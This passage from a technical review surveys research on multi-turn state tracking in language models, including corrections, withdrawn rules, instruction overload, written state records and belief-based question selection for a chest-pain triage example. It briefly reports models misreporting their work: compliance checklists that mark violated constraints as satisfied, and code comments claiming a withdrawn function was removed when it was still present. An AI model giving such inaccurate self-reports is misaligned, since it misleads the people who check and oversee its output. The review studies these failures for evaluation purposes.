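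The old mention continued to influence the models after a correction. Immediately after the correction, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. The test masked only the original mentions and left any later repetition of the new value visible, so this result does not show that the models had gone back to the old value.

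These results support the "append" and "select" parts of the append, select, deploy account. The evidence for "deploy" comes from requirements that models left out of their queries.

### Three kinds of omission

In simulated bookings, Dokme and Heck sorted the missing requirements according to what the model seemed to have available:

- In a structure omission, the probe finds little sign that the slot is active.
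- In a binding omission, the slot looks active, but the model prefers a wrong value when given the slot's name.
- In a deployment omission, the slot looks active and the model does not prefer a wrong value, yet the query leaves the slot out.

They then added the missing slot's name, but not its value, to the query and let the model complete it. The table shows how often this produced the correct value in the two models they report in most detail.

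| Kind of omission | Qwen 7B: cases | Repaired | Llama 8B: cases | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 230 | 47.8% | 152 | 12.5% |
| Binding | 38 | 13.2% | 28 | 3.6% |
| Deployment | 197 | 93.4% | 72 | 48.6% |
| Unclear | 222 | 55.4% | 113 | 13.3% |

For Qwen 7B, a bare reminder repaired nearly all the deployment omissions, so a checklist of slots would have helped even if it stored no values. Binding omissions need more than that. In the chest-pain call, a reminder to mention the time of onset could help a model that had left it out, but not one that still took the onset to be an hour ago. (A correction program that Dokme and Heck built on the slot probe had the same weakness.)

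The differences in repair rates may partly result from the method, since both the sorting and the repair involve giving the model the slot's name. Dokme and Heck therefore say that the categories predict which repairs will work but do not establish separate mechanisms inside the model. About a third of the omissions in these two models fit none of the three categories.

Using an outdated value was less common. Qwen 7B used the old value in 29 of 753 cases where the user had changed it, and Llama 8B did so in 121 of 884. Masking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 such errors in Qwen and 47 of 121 in Llama, while masking unrelated text corrected only about one in ten, so the old mention was causing many of these errors. Qwen's error rate of 4%, which is tolerable for restaurant searches, would be far too high for drug doses.

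### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe's failure shows only that one kind of classifier could not extract the information. The model may encode it in a more complicated form, spread it across several positions, or compute it while generating text. Dokme and Heck acknowledge this, and their results show how much a probe can miss.

Each model read pairs of dialogues that contained the same two candidate values but ended with different cues. It passed a pair only if it chose the valid value in both dialogues, which random guessing would achieve about a quarter of the time. Larger models did much better within each family. Qwen rose from 2.7% of pairs at 7B to 59.8% at 72B, and Llama from 21.0% at 8B to 72.1% at 70B. Qwen 7B's score suggests that it mostly gave the same answer regardless of the cue. When the probe chose the wrong value, Llama 70B still chose correctly 82% of the time.

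The probe results alone are therefore weak evidence that models cannot tell which value is current. The masking results are stronger evidence because they measure what influences the model's answer, and replaced values still influenced the largest models. Even Llama 70B failed on more than a quarter of the pairs. But these Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, so their steep improvement with size is a better guide to current systems than their error rates.

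### Lost in conversation

Errors in complete tasks are more direct evidence, because they don't depend on interpreting activations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took tasks that models could do well from one complete message and split them across several messages. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals the numbers over several messages.

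Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39% when each task was split into pieces and sent over several messages. When the models received the same pieces together as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original scores, so rewording the tasks was not the main cause of the drop. In the two models tested with different numbers of pieces, scores fell even when the task was split across only two messages.

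Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times with each model. They measured aptitude by the 90th-percentile score, which is close to a model's best result, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability more than doubled, and the gap averaged about 50 points. This inconsistency is a serious problem for a safety-critical service, because a good result in one test conversation is weak evidence of how the next will go.

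The models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier answers. They also gave too little weight to what the user said in the middle of the conversation. A program that delays the diagnosis phase until the history is complete addresses premature answers, and could do so even without a better record of the facts.

But these results are weak evidence of how a well-prompted model would perform. Laban and colleagues used a minimal system prompt that did not mention that information would arrive gradually or tell the model to wait for it. This is the short-prompt design, and a long prompt describing the phases might have prevented many of the premature answers. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the decline to a breakdown in interaction between user and model, not to a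 lack of capability. But its remedy is a separate component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, so it gives little support for prompting alone.

Repeating the facts helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 93.0% with complete instructions and 59.1% when they were split across turns. Restating everything the user had said raised the lower score to 65.3% when done at every turn and to 76.6% when done once at the end. The model's earlier attempts were still in the transcript, which may explain why a complete list of facts did not fully restore its performance.

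### Long system prompts with many rules

A prompt-only system has to put every phase, safety rule and exception into its system prompt, and the model has to apply the right ones at each turn. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules that a program could check, such as word limits and forbidden words. With 80 or more rules, no model produced a response that obeyed all of them, regardless of how the rules were formatted or whether they were in the system prompt or the user's message.

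A model can fail this test while following most of its instructions. A model that followed each of the 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its responses. How much this matters depends on which rules it breaks, since exceeding a word limit is much less harmful than failing to ask about breathlessness.

Models can fail to follow even a few rules if the rules are demanding. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested 15 models. The strongest satisfied all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven, and twelve models fell below half at three or fewer. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports a distinct drop in performance for nearly all models beyond 15 constraints. Most models followed rules near the start of the list more reliably, but Claude and Gemini models did better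 with later ones, so putting the most important rule first is not a dependable fix.

These thresholds differ partly because the rules differ, as Kutomanov (2026) points out in *Instruction Capacity*. The paper also reviews tests closer to real use. In one test built from the instructions of real agent applications, the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of those instructions. In another, GPT-5 met every requirement in 77.9% of dialogues written by experts. The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of model. In a test with ten instructions at once, a language-model judge passed 65.7% of responses, while a program passed 21.3%.

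Models also follow rules less reliably as a conversation continues. Kutomanov describes a test over 50 turns in which compliance fell by more than 11% with one rule and by more than 38% with several. Varshney and Yadav tested shorter conversations and found that an 8B model's compliance fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth.

Most of these tests concern formatting or wording, so they are only indirect evidence about clinical protocols. They also don't show that a record of the patient's facts would help, because the rules the models didn't follow were already in the text. They better support giving the model fewer rules at a time, as AMIE does with separate instructions for each phase.

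### How much of the decline remains in 2026

Newer models still do worse when a request changes during the conversation, but the loss can be small. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models on conversations in which the user reveals a detail, corrects a detail or switches to a related task. Each kind of change occurred twice, separately or in combination. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy.

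| Task | One complete message | Details revealed | Details corrected | Task switched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 87.5% | 80.5% |
| Database queries | 80.0% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Web research | 65.0% | 46.0% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Software repair | 86.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |

GPT 5.5's score fell by only two points in maths and three in database queries after two corrections. Switching tasks lowered its score more in both. Some of the other differences are hard to interpret because the samples are small. For example, the drop from 86% to 80% in software repair is a difference of three tasks out of 50. Some other models scored zero in software repair when all three changes occurred. GPT 5.1 did so after using up its limit on tool calls, so it failed to finish but may still have tracked the request.

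Other tests show much larger losses. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses the method of splitting a whole task into pieces. Eight models averaged 91.7% when they received the task in one message and 55.4% when they received it gradually. The average includes two small 8B models, but newer models declined too. GPT-5.6-Luna fell from 95.1% to 76.7% in maths, though only from 96% to 93% in programming.

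With gradual disclosure, five of the eight models had database scores of either 42% or 43%, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and a much smaller open model. Models of such different ability would not normally score nearly the same, so something in the test itself may be limiting them. Missing information is not an obvious explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the simulated user conveyed the necessary details in 98.6% of the messages they checked.

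The comparison of rejected and accepted changes is more informative. When a user proposed a change and then rejected it, average accuracy fell by a further 8.1 points. Two neutral questions about the same detail lowered it by 4.4 points, so the extra discussion alone may explain around half of the drop. But models also used values that the user had rejected. In one problem, Jairus earned $0.80 per task. The user suggested $0.90 and then said that the revision did not work, but GPT-5.6-Luna still used $0.90 in its calculation.

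Models can perform much worse when users change their minds many times. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on dialogues in which users replace the value of each requirement up to five times and add requirements that they later withdraw. Claude Opus 4.7 earned full marks on 59.2% of tasks when it received the final request directly, but on 18.4% in the hardest dialogues. GPT-5.4 fell from 60.8% to 22.4%.

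Length alone did not cause this drop. The average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.469 for the dialogues with changes, and 0.734 for a control with the same number of turns but no changes. But the control's first message contained the whole request, so the comparison does not separate the effect of corrections from that of receiving information gradually.

There is less medical evidence on stronger models. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on follow-up questions from real patients, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to poor tracking. By contrast, *MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants still use earlier evidence as a conversation develops, and found that GPT-5's performance was nearly stable while open models deteriorated much more. GPT-5 used the right evidence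 at all three stages for 76 of 100 questions, but it could also retrieve evidence with a tool, so it was not relying only on the transcript.

One or two corrections usually lower a strong 2026 model's score by a few points. GPT 5.5 lost between 7% and 19% of its original score when it faced a mixture of changes, and dozens of turns full of revisions can wipe out most of a strong model's score. Single-message benchmarks are a poor guide to which model's score will fall least. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that the ranking of five models by their scores on complete tasks differed from their ranking by how much they lost when the information arrived gradually.

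Some of the remaining errors occur even when the model has a correct statement of the user's request. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request after each turn of the maths conversations. It was right 96% of the time when the user had corrected two details, and 82% when the user had switched tasks twice. They also gave GPT 5.5 a correct restatement of the request at every turn while it wrote database queries. This raised its accuracy after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the complete request in one message.

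## Whether a written state changes what the model does

A written state can be wrong, or it can be right but have no effect on the model's reply. Better state tracking fixes only the first problem. Both problems appear in experiments on small models, and the few tests on larger models suggest that the second is harder to fix.

### Asking a model to write its own state

The easiest way to add a state is to ask the model to write one. Varshney and Yadav tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in 240 scripted conversations of four to eight turns. The user asked for short texts while adding, changing and withdrawing formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, with at most three rules in force at once. In one version, the model replied as usual. In the other, the system prompt required it to begin each reply with a list of current and withdrawn rules, which a program removed before checking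 the answer.

| | Plain chat | State written first |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules followed | 79.3% | 58.7% |
| Withdrawn rules still followed | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Conversations without any error | 27.5% | 8.8% |

Every result got worse when the model wrote out the state. Its lists of rules matched the true state on only 0.3% of turns, because it left out rules, confused one kind with another, invented rules from the content of the task and never recorded that a rule had been withdrawn. Some lists may have been nearly right, since one mislabelled rule was enough to make the whole state count as wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the answers got worse because the model relied on incorrect lists or because writing a list disrupted the answer.

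Newer models write much better records, as GPT 5.1 did in Tack and colleagues' maths conversations. The 0.3% figure is therefore a reason for caution with small models, but weak evidence of what a current model would write.

### Supplying a perfect record

Varshney and Yadav then eliminated tracking errors by placing their perfect record, compiled from the script, before every user message. The table shows the results for 300 further conversations with the same untrained model.

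| Record supplied | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Current rules only | 87.7% | 14.8% |
| Current rules, plus withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading | 87.1% | 38.0% |

Both records helped the model follow the current rules, but neither reduced relapse, in which the model keeps following a withdrawn rule. The record that named the withdrawn rules almost tripled relapse. Varshney and Yadav conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule makes this model more likely to follow it, even if the mention is a prohibition.

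Other evidence suggests that mentioning a withdrawal can help. In the coding dialogues of *Dead text or binding clause?*, the user asks for several extra helper functions and later withdraws one request. Adding a sentence that recorded the withdrawal lowered Qwen3-8B's relapse rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while the rate was 14.0% with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. A sentence that replaced the withdrawn request with a positive instruction lowered the rate further, to 4.7%. It is hard to say why the two experiments' results conflict, because they differ in model, task and wording, and the "do not follow" list was repeated at every turn. For the caller with chest pain, the cautious choice is to keep the withdrawn onset time in the program's store and send the model only "onset: last night".

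*Dead text or binding clause?* also tested a more drastic method that compiles the whole dialogue into one new request containing only the current rules. None of the 2,968 usable answers relapsed, although 6.7% to 10.6% of answers contained code that the checker couldn't parse. In Varshney and Yadav's test, the transcript still contained the old rule and the model's earlier answers that followed it, which may explain why a list of current rules didn't reduce relapse there.

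Removing the transcript deprives the model of anything the record omits. *ABBEL* (2025) compared agents that had the full history with agents that had only a written summary of their beliefs, updated at each step. Models generally did worse with the summary alone, and the gap was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A record can also help a program that checks the answers, even if the model would have ignored it. In the coding dialogues, 25.0% of answers relapsed when the checker had no record of which rules the user had withdrawn. When the checker had that record and could report violations to the model, the rate fell to 2.5% with the same token budget, mostly because the checker could now detect the error.

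### From the state to the action

A model can apply a recorded word limit directly, but in many tasks it also has to work out what the state implies for its next action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied an agent that must archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. Background events lock or unlock files, and the agent learns which file changed but not its new setting, so it has to reconstruct the current state from the history. At 400 saved decision points, two small models acted immediately, after receiving a correct table of every file's lock setting, or after reasoning. The table below shows how many of their attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one.

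| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No table, no reasoning | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Correct table, no reasoning | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| Own reasoning, no table | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The table of locks made each attempt safer, but both models made more than twice as many attempts. As a result, Qwen3-8B tried to touch locked files more often in total, including some that the table listed as locked. This side effect is harmful where acting is riskier than checking. The models' own reasoning worked much better than the table, and filler text of the same length had no effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered. No condition combined the table with reasoning, as a real system normally would, so the experiment does not show whether a written record helps a model that reasons.

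Old notes can do harm once the situation changes. Mouseli and Moayedi took cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its old notes were in the prompt and in 10 of 75 when they were not. Fresh reasoning reduced the errors with notes from 31 to 21. In a rerun with reasoning, labelling each event with its place in the sequence halved the errors, from 26 to 13. Time stamps on the entries of a patient record might help in the same way and would be easy to add.

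Models also have trouble acting on a state that contains probabilities. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, play repeated two-player games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. Probes estimated the opponent's strategy from the models' activations. Choosing the best response to that estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently improve their payoffs. The models were told to answer with only the letter of the chosen action, so a model that writes out the calculation first might do better.

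### Training a model to obey its record

Varshney and Yadav also tried to fix the problem by training the model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write the state and follow it when answering, then trained it further on its own outputs, keeping only turns with a correct state, full compliance and no relapse. The trained model wrote the state exactly right on 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rule, and on 51% in a test that included new kinds.

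It also relapsed far more often, with the rate on familiar kinds of rule rising from 11.0% to 25.8%. Relapse rose just as much when the training did not teach the model to write the state, so that part was not the cause. Training on single messages, in which no rule was withdrawn, also raised the rate. Apparently the model was learning to obey rules in general, including those that no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B relapsed often even before training, and the same procedure left its rate almost unchanged.

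The filter had removed relapses from the training examples, so the model had no examples of what to avoid. Varshney and Yadav therefore added a short round of preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers to the same conversation, one marked as better. In most pairs, the worse answer followed a withdrawn rule and the better one passed every check. After 17 minutes of training on 931 pairs, relapse on familiar kinds of rule fell to 4.2%, half the rate of the untrained model when it was given a perfect list of current rules. The accuracy of the written state hardly changed, at 89%, so the improvement came almost entirely from the model following that state more reliably.

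The benefit depended on the content of the pairs. Swapping the labels on half of them removed it, and using only pairs about current rules made relapse worse. Training also lowered the model's score on a standard test of single-message instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%. In a second training run, relapse on the broader test was only slightly below the original model's rate (9.7% against 12.4%), a difference that could be due to chance.

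### Rebuilding the state or correcting the output

A program can use a written state to correct the model's output, which works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Dokme and Heck compared several ways of correcting database queries in simulated bookings, using five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 user goals per model.

In prompted reconstruction, the same model writes out every slot and value before each query, and a program turns this list into the query. The trained tracker does this with a separate small model. The State–Action Controller selectively edits the model's own query. A probe uses the model's activations to estimate how likely each slot is to be active. The controller adds a missing slot if the estimate is above 70%. It proposes deleting an existing slot if the estimate is below 50%, but keeps the slot if the user's words still support it. It takes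 new values from the user's latest explicit statement.

The repair rate in the table is the share of wrong queries that a method fixes, and the preservation rate is the share of correct queries that it keeps correct. A harmful edit makes a correct query wrong.

| Method | Task success | Exactly correct queries | Repair rate | Preservation rate | Harmful edits per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own query | 27.2% | 31.8% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
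| Prompted reconstruction, no examples | 32.8% | 35.3% | 20.9% | 50.3% | 0.73 |
| Prompted reconstruction, ten examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 25.1% | 52.3% | 0.77 |
| Trained tracker | 37.2% | 54.9% | 40.2% | 65.4% | 0.65 |
| State–Action Controller | 37.1% | 62.1% | 40.1% | 96.5% | 0.07 |
| Correct query supplied | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | – | – |

The fairest comparison is between the trained tracker and the controller, because both learned from the same decision points. They corrected the same share of wrong queries and achieved the same task success, but the tracker introduced errors into about a third of the queries that were already right, compared with fewer than 4% for the controller.

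Rebuilding the state damages correct queries because it can introduce an error in any slot, even one that was already correct. Suppose a query has five slots and the tracker fills each one correctly 90% of the time, independently. It will get the whole query right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), even if the model's own draft was perfect. The controller changes only the slots where the evidence suggests a mistake, so it doesn't risk new errors in most of the query.

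Prompted reconstruction broke half of the correct queries but still raised task success, because more than two thirds of the models' own queries were wrong. This trade-off gets worse as models improve, since there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that reconstruction could break. Correct entries in a patient record can be lost in the same way if a model rewrites the record after every message instead of proposing changes to single entries.

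The thresholds can also be set more cautiously, so that the controller makes no change over a wider range of estimates. With this setting, it preserved 99.5% of correct queries and made one harmful edit per hundred goals, but it repaired only 26.8% of wrong queries, and task success fell to 34.9%. Which setting is better depends on how much worse it is to introduce an error than to leave one in place.

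The controller's advantage over the unaided models persisted when GPT-4o-mini reworded the simulated users' messages. On turns from human-written dialogues, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries by 16 percentage points and made a correct query wrong on about 1% of turns. But it needs the model's activations, which the commercial interfaces to closed models don't provide. It also fixed only 13% of the omissions in which the model favoured a wrong value, compared with 83% of those in which the model had left out a slot it could have filled. Even with nearly perfect queries, only 42.3% of conversations succeeded, so many of the failures had causes other than the state in the query. Dokme and Heck say they do not intend the controller as a safety mechanism for high-stakes use.

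### What a state log reveals about a reply

A clinician can read a written state to see why the system replied as it did, and correct the state if it is wrong. Both uses assume that the reply depends on the state. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this assumption on 12 models by editing an intermediate record and asking for the final answer again. They chose tasks in which the record determines the correct answer. In one, the model marks a chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false criteria and adds up the points, so changing a criterion from true to false changes the correct score.

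The models' answers often agreed with their own records before the records were edited. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in agreement fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points when the answer also had to agree with the edited record. Some drops were much larger. When predicting the output of short programs, Qwen3-235B agreed with its own step-by-step trace in 74% of cases, but it agreed both before and after the edit in only 16%. The model probably had little need for the trace because it could work out the output from the code, which was still in the prompt.

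A model can sensibly ignore an edit to its trace. If someone inserts an error, a model that recalculates from the code will still give the right output for the original program, but a reader who relied on the trace to explain the answer would be misled. Somov and colleagues also found that models tended to follow edits that introduced errors more reliably than edits that corrected them, which is the opposite of what a physician correcting a patient record needs.

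Firmer instructions to follow the record helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed its record to an external tool that calculated the answer. This is a good reason to let code do such calculations, but it doesn't apply to diagnosis, where no fixed formula can determine the right reply from the record. Somov and colleagues also turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so models that reason at length before answering may use their records differently.

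Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments suggest that the lines stating the facts can affect an agent's action less than the rest of its reasoning does. When they edited only the statements about locks in the model's finished reasoning, the agent's move changed in one case. When they replaced the whole text with reasoning written for a history in which the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning. The action seems to follow the conclusion and plan, so an auditor who sees only a list of facts may miss the text that most affects what the agent does.

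A reply can also include a statement that an instruction was followed when it was not. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, some answers contained a withdrawn helper function next to a comment that it had been removed. A better test of a log than looking for such statements is to change one entry, run the same turn again and check whether the reply changes as it should. For a medical system, this could mean adding a drug allergy to the record and checking whether the treatment plan still includes the drug.

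### Tests on larger models

Most of these experiments use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and their tasks are formatting, bookings, games and file locks. Larger models sometimes don't make the errors that a written record could correct. In the coding dialogues, Qwen3-8B's relapse rate rose from 1.1% with two extra rules to 40.3% with eight, but Qwen3-Max never relapsed in 600 answers, nor did Kimi K2.7 Code in 594. In the two-player games, Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap between GPT-5.4 mini's beliefs and its actions largely disappeared when there were two possible moves but returned with three.

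When requirements are harder, models still sometimes break rules they can restate correctly. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, a simulated user pressed for changes, for example more novelty or an extra component. When asked in separate calls to restate the brief, the models did so almost perfectly, yet many of their final proposals departed from it. The table shows the share of conversations in which a model restated the constraints correctly but its proposal stretched or broke at least one, according to two auto-raters.

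| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 as auto-rater | GPT-5.4 as auto-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The two auto-raters disagree so much that the exact levels mean little, and Claude Opus 4.6 classified most of the departures as stretching a constraint, not breaking it. Human raters, whose results are clearer, found an outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and 7.7% of those written in a single turn. Part of this increase may be a reasonable response to a user who keeps asking for more, though the same requests barely affected GPT-5.4's adherence to the constraints.

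Kruthof also had the models revisit the brief after the second and fourth turns, which resembles a self-written state. The share of conversations with departures fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but stayed at 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and barely changed for Llama. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 26 of 26 conversations to 11 of 20 among those whose final answer fitted within the length limit. A reminder can evidently help a capable model, but its effect has to be measured for each model.

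The models' own compliance checklists did not reveal the errors. The five commercial models departed from a constraint 282 times, and in 229 of those cases the constraint appeared in the checklist at the end of the proposal. The models marked it as satisfied in 223 of the 229 and never flagged a problem. Kruthof recommends checking the proposal itself against the constraints.

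## Tracking competing hypotheses and deciding when to stop asking

A record can list a formatting rule because the rule is either in force or withdrawn. Chest pain, however, may have any of several causes, and a system often has to act before the cause is established. It therefore needs a hypothesis set, which lists the possible causes, and a belief state, which represents how likely each one is. It also needs some measure of how harmful a mistake would be.

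### One question about chest pain

Suppose the caller hasn't yet said whether her pain comes on with exertion. The table shows how her answer would change the probability the system assigns to each of three possible causes. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Heart attack | Reflux | Muscle strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the question | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Chance of "yes" under each cause | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
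| Belief after "yes" | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Belief after "no" | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

The update works as it did for the flight to Boston or Austin. For a "yes", the products are 0.08, 0.06 and 0.09. They add up to 0.23, the overall chance of a "yes".

Expected information gain measures how much a question reduces uncertainty on average. Uncertainty here means entropy, H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s), in bits. It is zero when one cause is certain and about 1.58 bits when three causes are equally likely. For a question *q* with possible answers *y*,

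EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y P(y | q) · H(b_y)

where b_y is the belief after answer *y*. The caller's case starts at 1.30 bits. A "yes" leads to 1.57 bits and a "no" to 1.01, so the question is worth 1.30 − (0.23 × 1.57 + 0.77 × 1.01) ≈ 0.16 bits. A "yes" leaves the system less certain than before, although it is the more alarming answer.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an equivalent form of the measure, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the cause were known. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) describes an agent that asks about whatever is missing from its record, and treats this common shortcut as a rough way of maximising information gain. The equivalent form shows that the shortcut works only when the answer depends on the cause. For example, whether the caller was born in an even-numbered month is also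 missing from the record and hard to predict, but the answer would reveal nothing about the cause of her chest pain.

### When another question is worth its cost

Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to a missed heart attack, 5 to a needless referral, and 0 to a correct decision. If *p* is the probability of a heart attack, keeping the caller at home has an expected loss of 100*p* and referring her has an expected loss of 5(1 − *p*). Referral has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 5/105, or roughly 0.05. After a "yes", the system should therefore refer her, even though muscle strain is the most likely cause.

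A system that stores only a ranked list of hypotheses doesn't have enough information to make this decision. The order is reflux, strain, heart attack both before the question and after a "no", but the probability of a heart attack falls from 0.10 to 0.026, which is enough to change the right decision from referral to no referral.

The same costs give a stopping rule. If the system acts now, its best choice is to refer, at an expected cost of 0.90 × 5 = 4.5. If it asks about exertion first, it will refer needlessly with probability 0.15 and miss a heart attack with probability 0.02, for an expected cost of 0.75 + 2 = 2.75. The question saves 1.75 units. It is worth asking if the delay and effort cost less than that, and otherwise the system should refer her at once. (This looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue two questions that are useful only together.)

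A system that chooses questions by information gain alone can ask the wrong one. For example, a question might separate reflux from strain perfectly but leave the probability of a heart attack at 0.10 whatever she answers. It would yield about 0.83 bits, five times as much as the question about exertion, but it couldn't change the decision to refer. If her answer pointed to reflux, the probabilities would become 0.90 for reflux and 0.10 for a heart attack. A system designed to stop at 90% confidence would then stop and diagnose reflux, even though the probability of a heart attack was still twice the referral threshold.

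### Words, written numbers and calculated beliefs

A system can record how likely each hypothesis is as words in a prompt ("probably reflux, heart attack possible"), as percentages that the model writes, or as the output of a separate Bayesian calculation. A program can compare a percentage with a threshold such as 0.05, but not a word like "possible". However, the model may have written the percentage without weighing the evidence correctly. A Bayesian calculation gets the arithmetic right, but someone has to supply the probabilities it starts from.

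In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) compared beliefs calculated outside the model with beliefs expressed in words. They tested GPT-4o on a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Listening deducts 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door deducts 100. The engine updates the probabilities after each observation and shows the model only the updated probabilities, without the history.

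| | Latest observation only | Belief in words | External calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe door opened | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average number of times listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average discounted score | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |

In this stopping problem, the model must decide when to stop listening and open a door. The right door earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 100. After one reading, the model has an 85% chance of choosing correctly, so the average score for opening a door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points. Two readings that agree raise the chance to 97% and the average to about +6.7. GPT-4o always opened a door on its first turn without the engine, but usually listened first with it.

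The result gives only weak support for calculation over words. In a separate run with the same settings, the engine succeeded in 21 of 25 games (84%), compared with 80% for the other two conditions. The recorded probabilities for the belief in words also stayed at 50–50, so it hardly functioned as a belief. The scoring program also assigned 50–50 when it found no usable numbers. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to test step-by-step reasoning too, but cut it for lack of budget. On a larger task, a simulated network attack with 64 possible states, the average score was −2.80 with the engine and 7.87 with a belief in words, but both figures were too uncertain to show which did better.

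Filbry and colleagues conclude that newer models may not need the separate programs now built to force correct probability updates. They tested whether models' stated probabilities are coherent and change correctly with new evidence. An agent that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to its only alternative is incoherent, because it would pay 1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns 1. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. With code execution, they could also approximate cases that have no exact formula.

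Their main test uses invented proteins, and the benchmark sets the starting probabilities and the chance of each measurement. Similarly, the designers of the tiger puzzle set the 85%. In medicine, nobody gives the system the correct probability that a patient with reflux will report pain on exertion. A separate program can still make sure the calculation happens on every turn and leaves a record, but the result is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses.

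### False precision

A figure as precise as 0.026 can still rest on guesses. If only 60% of heart attack patients would report exertional pain, rather than 80%, the probability of a heart attack after a "no" is 0.051 instead of 0.026, and referral becomes the right choice. When a plausible change to one estimate reverses the decision like this, the sensible response is to ask another question or refer. A system can find such cases by repeating the calculation over a range of estimates.

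Some systems treat other kinds of scores as probabilities. *MedKGI* (2025) selects questions by information gain, but it sets each disease's initial probability from the similarity between numerical representations of the disease's name and the patient's symptoms. This similarity doesn't measure how common a disease is, so a rare disease whose name is closely associated with the symptoms could start with far too high a probability.

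Other systems ask a language model for the estimates. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.8 Flash to build a Bayesian network, a table of weighted links between risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The network's probabilities were badly overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the probabilities by a constant and converts the results back to probabilities, roughly halved the error on one dataset, where the best constant was about 5. With two possible causes, that correction changes 97% and 3% to 67% and 33%. If the second cause were a heart attack, the patient would be kept at home based on the uncorrected estimate but sent to hospital based on the corrected one.

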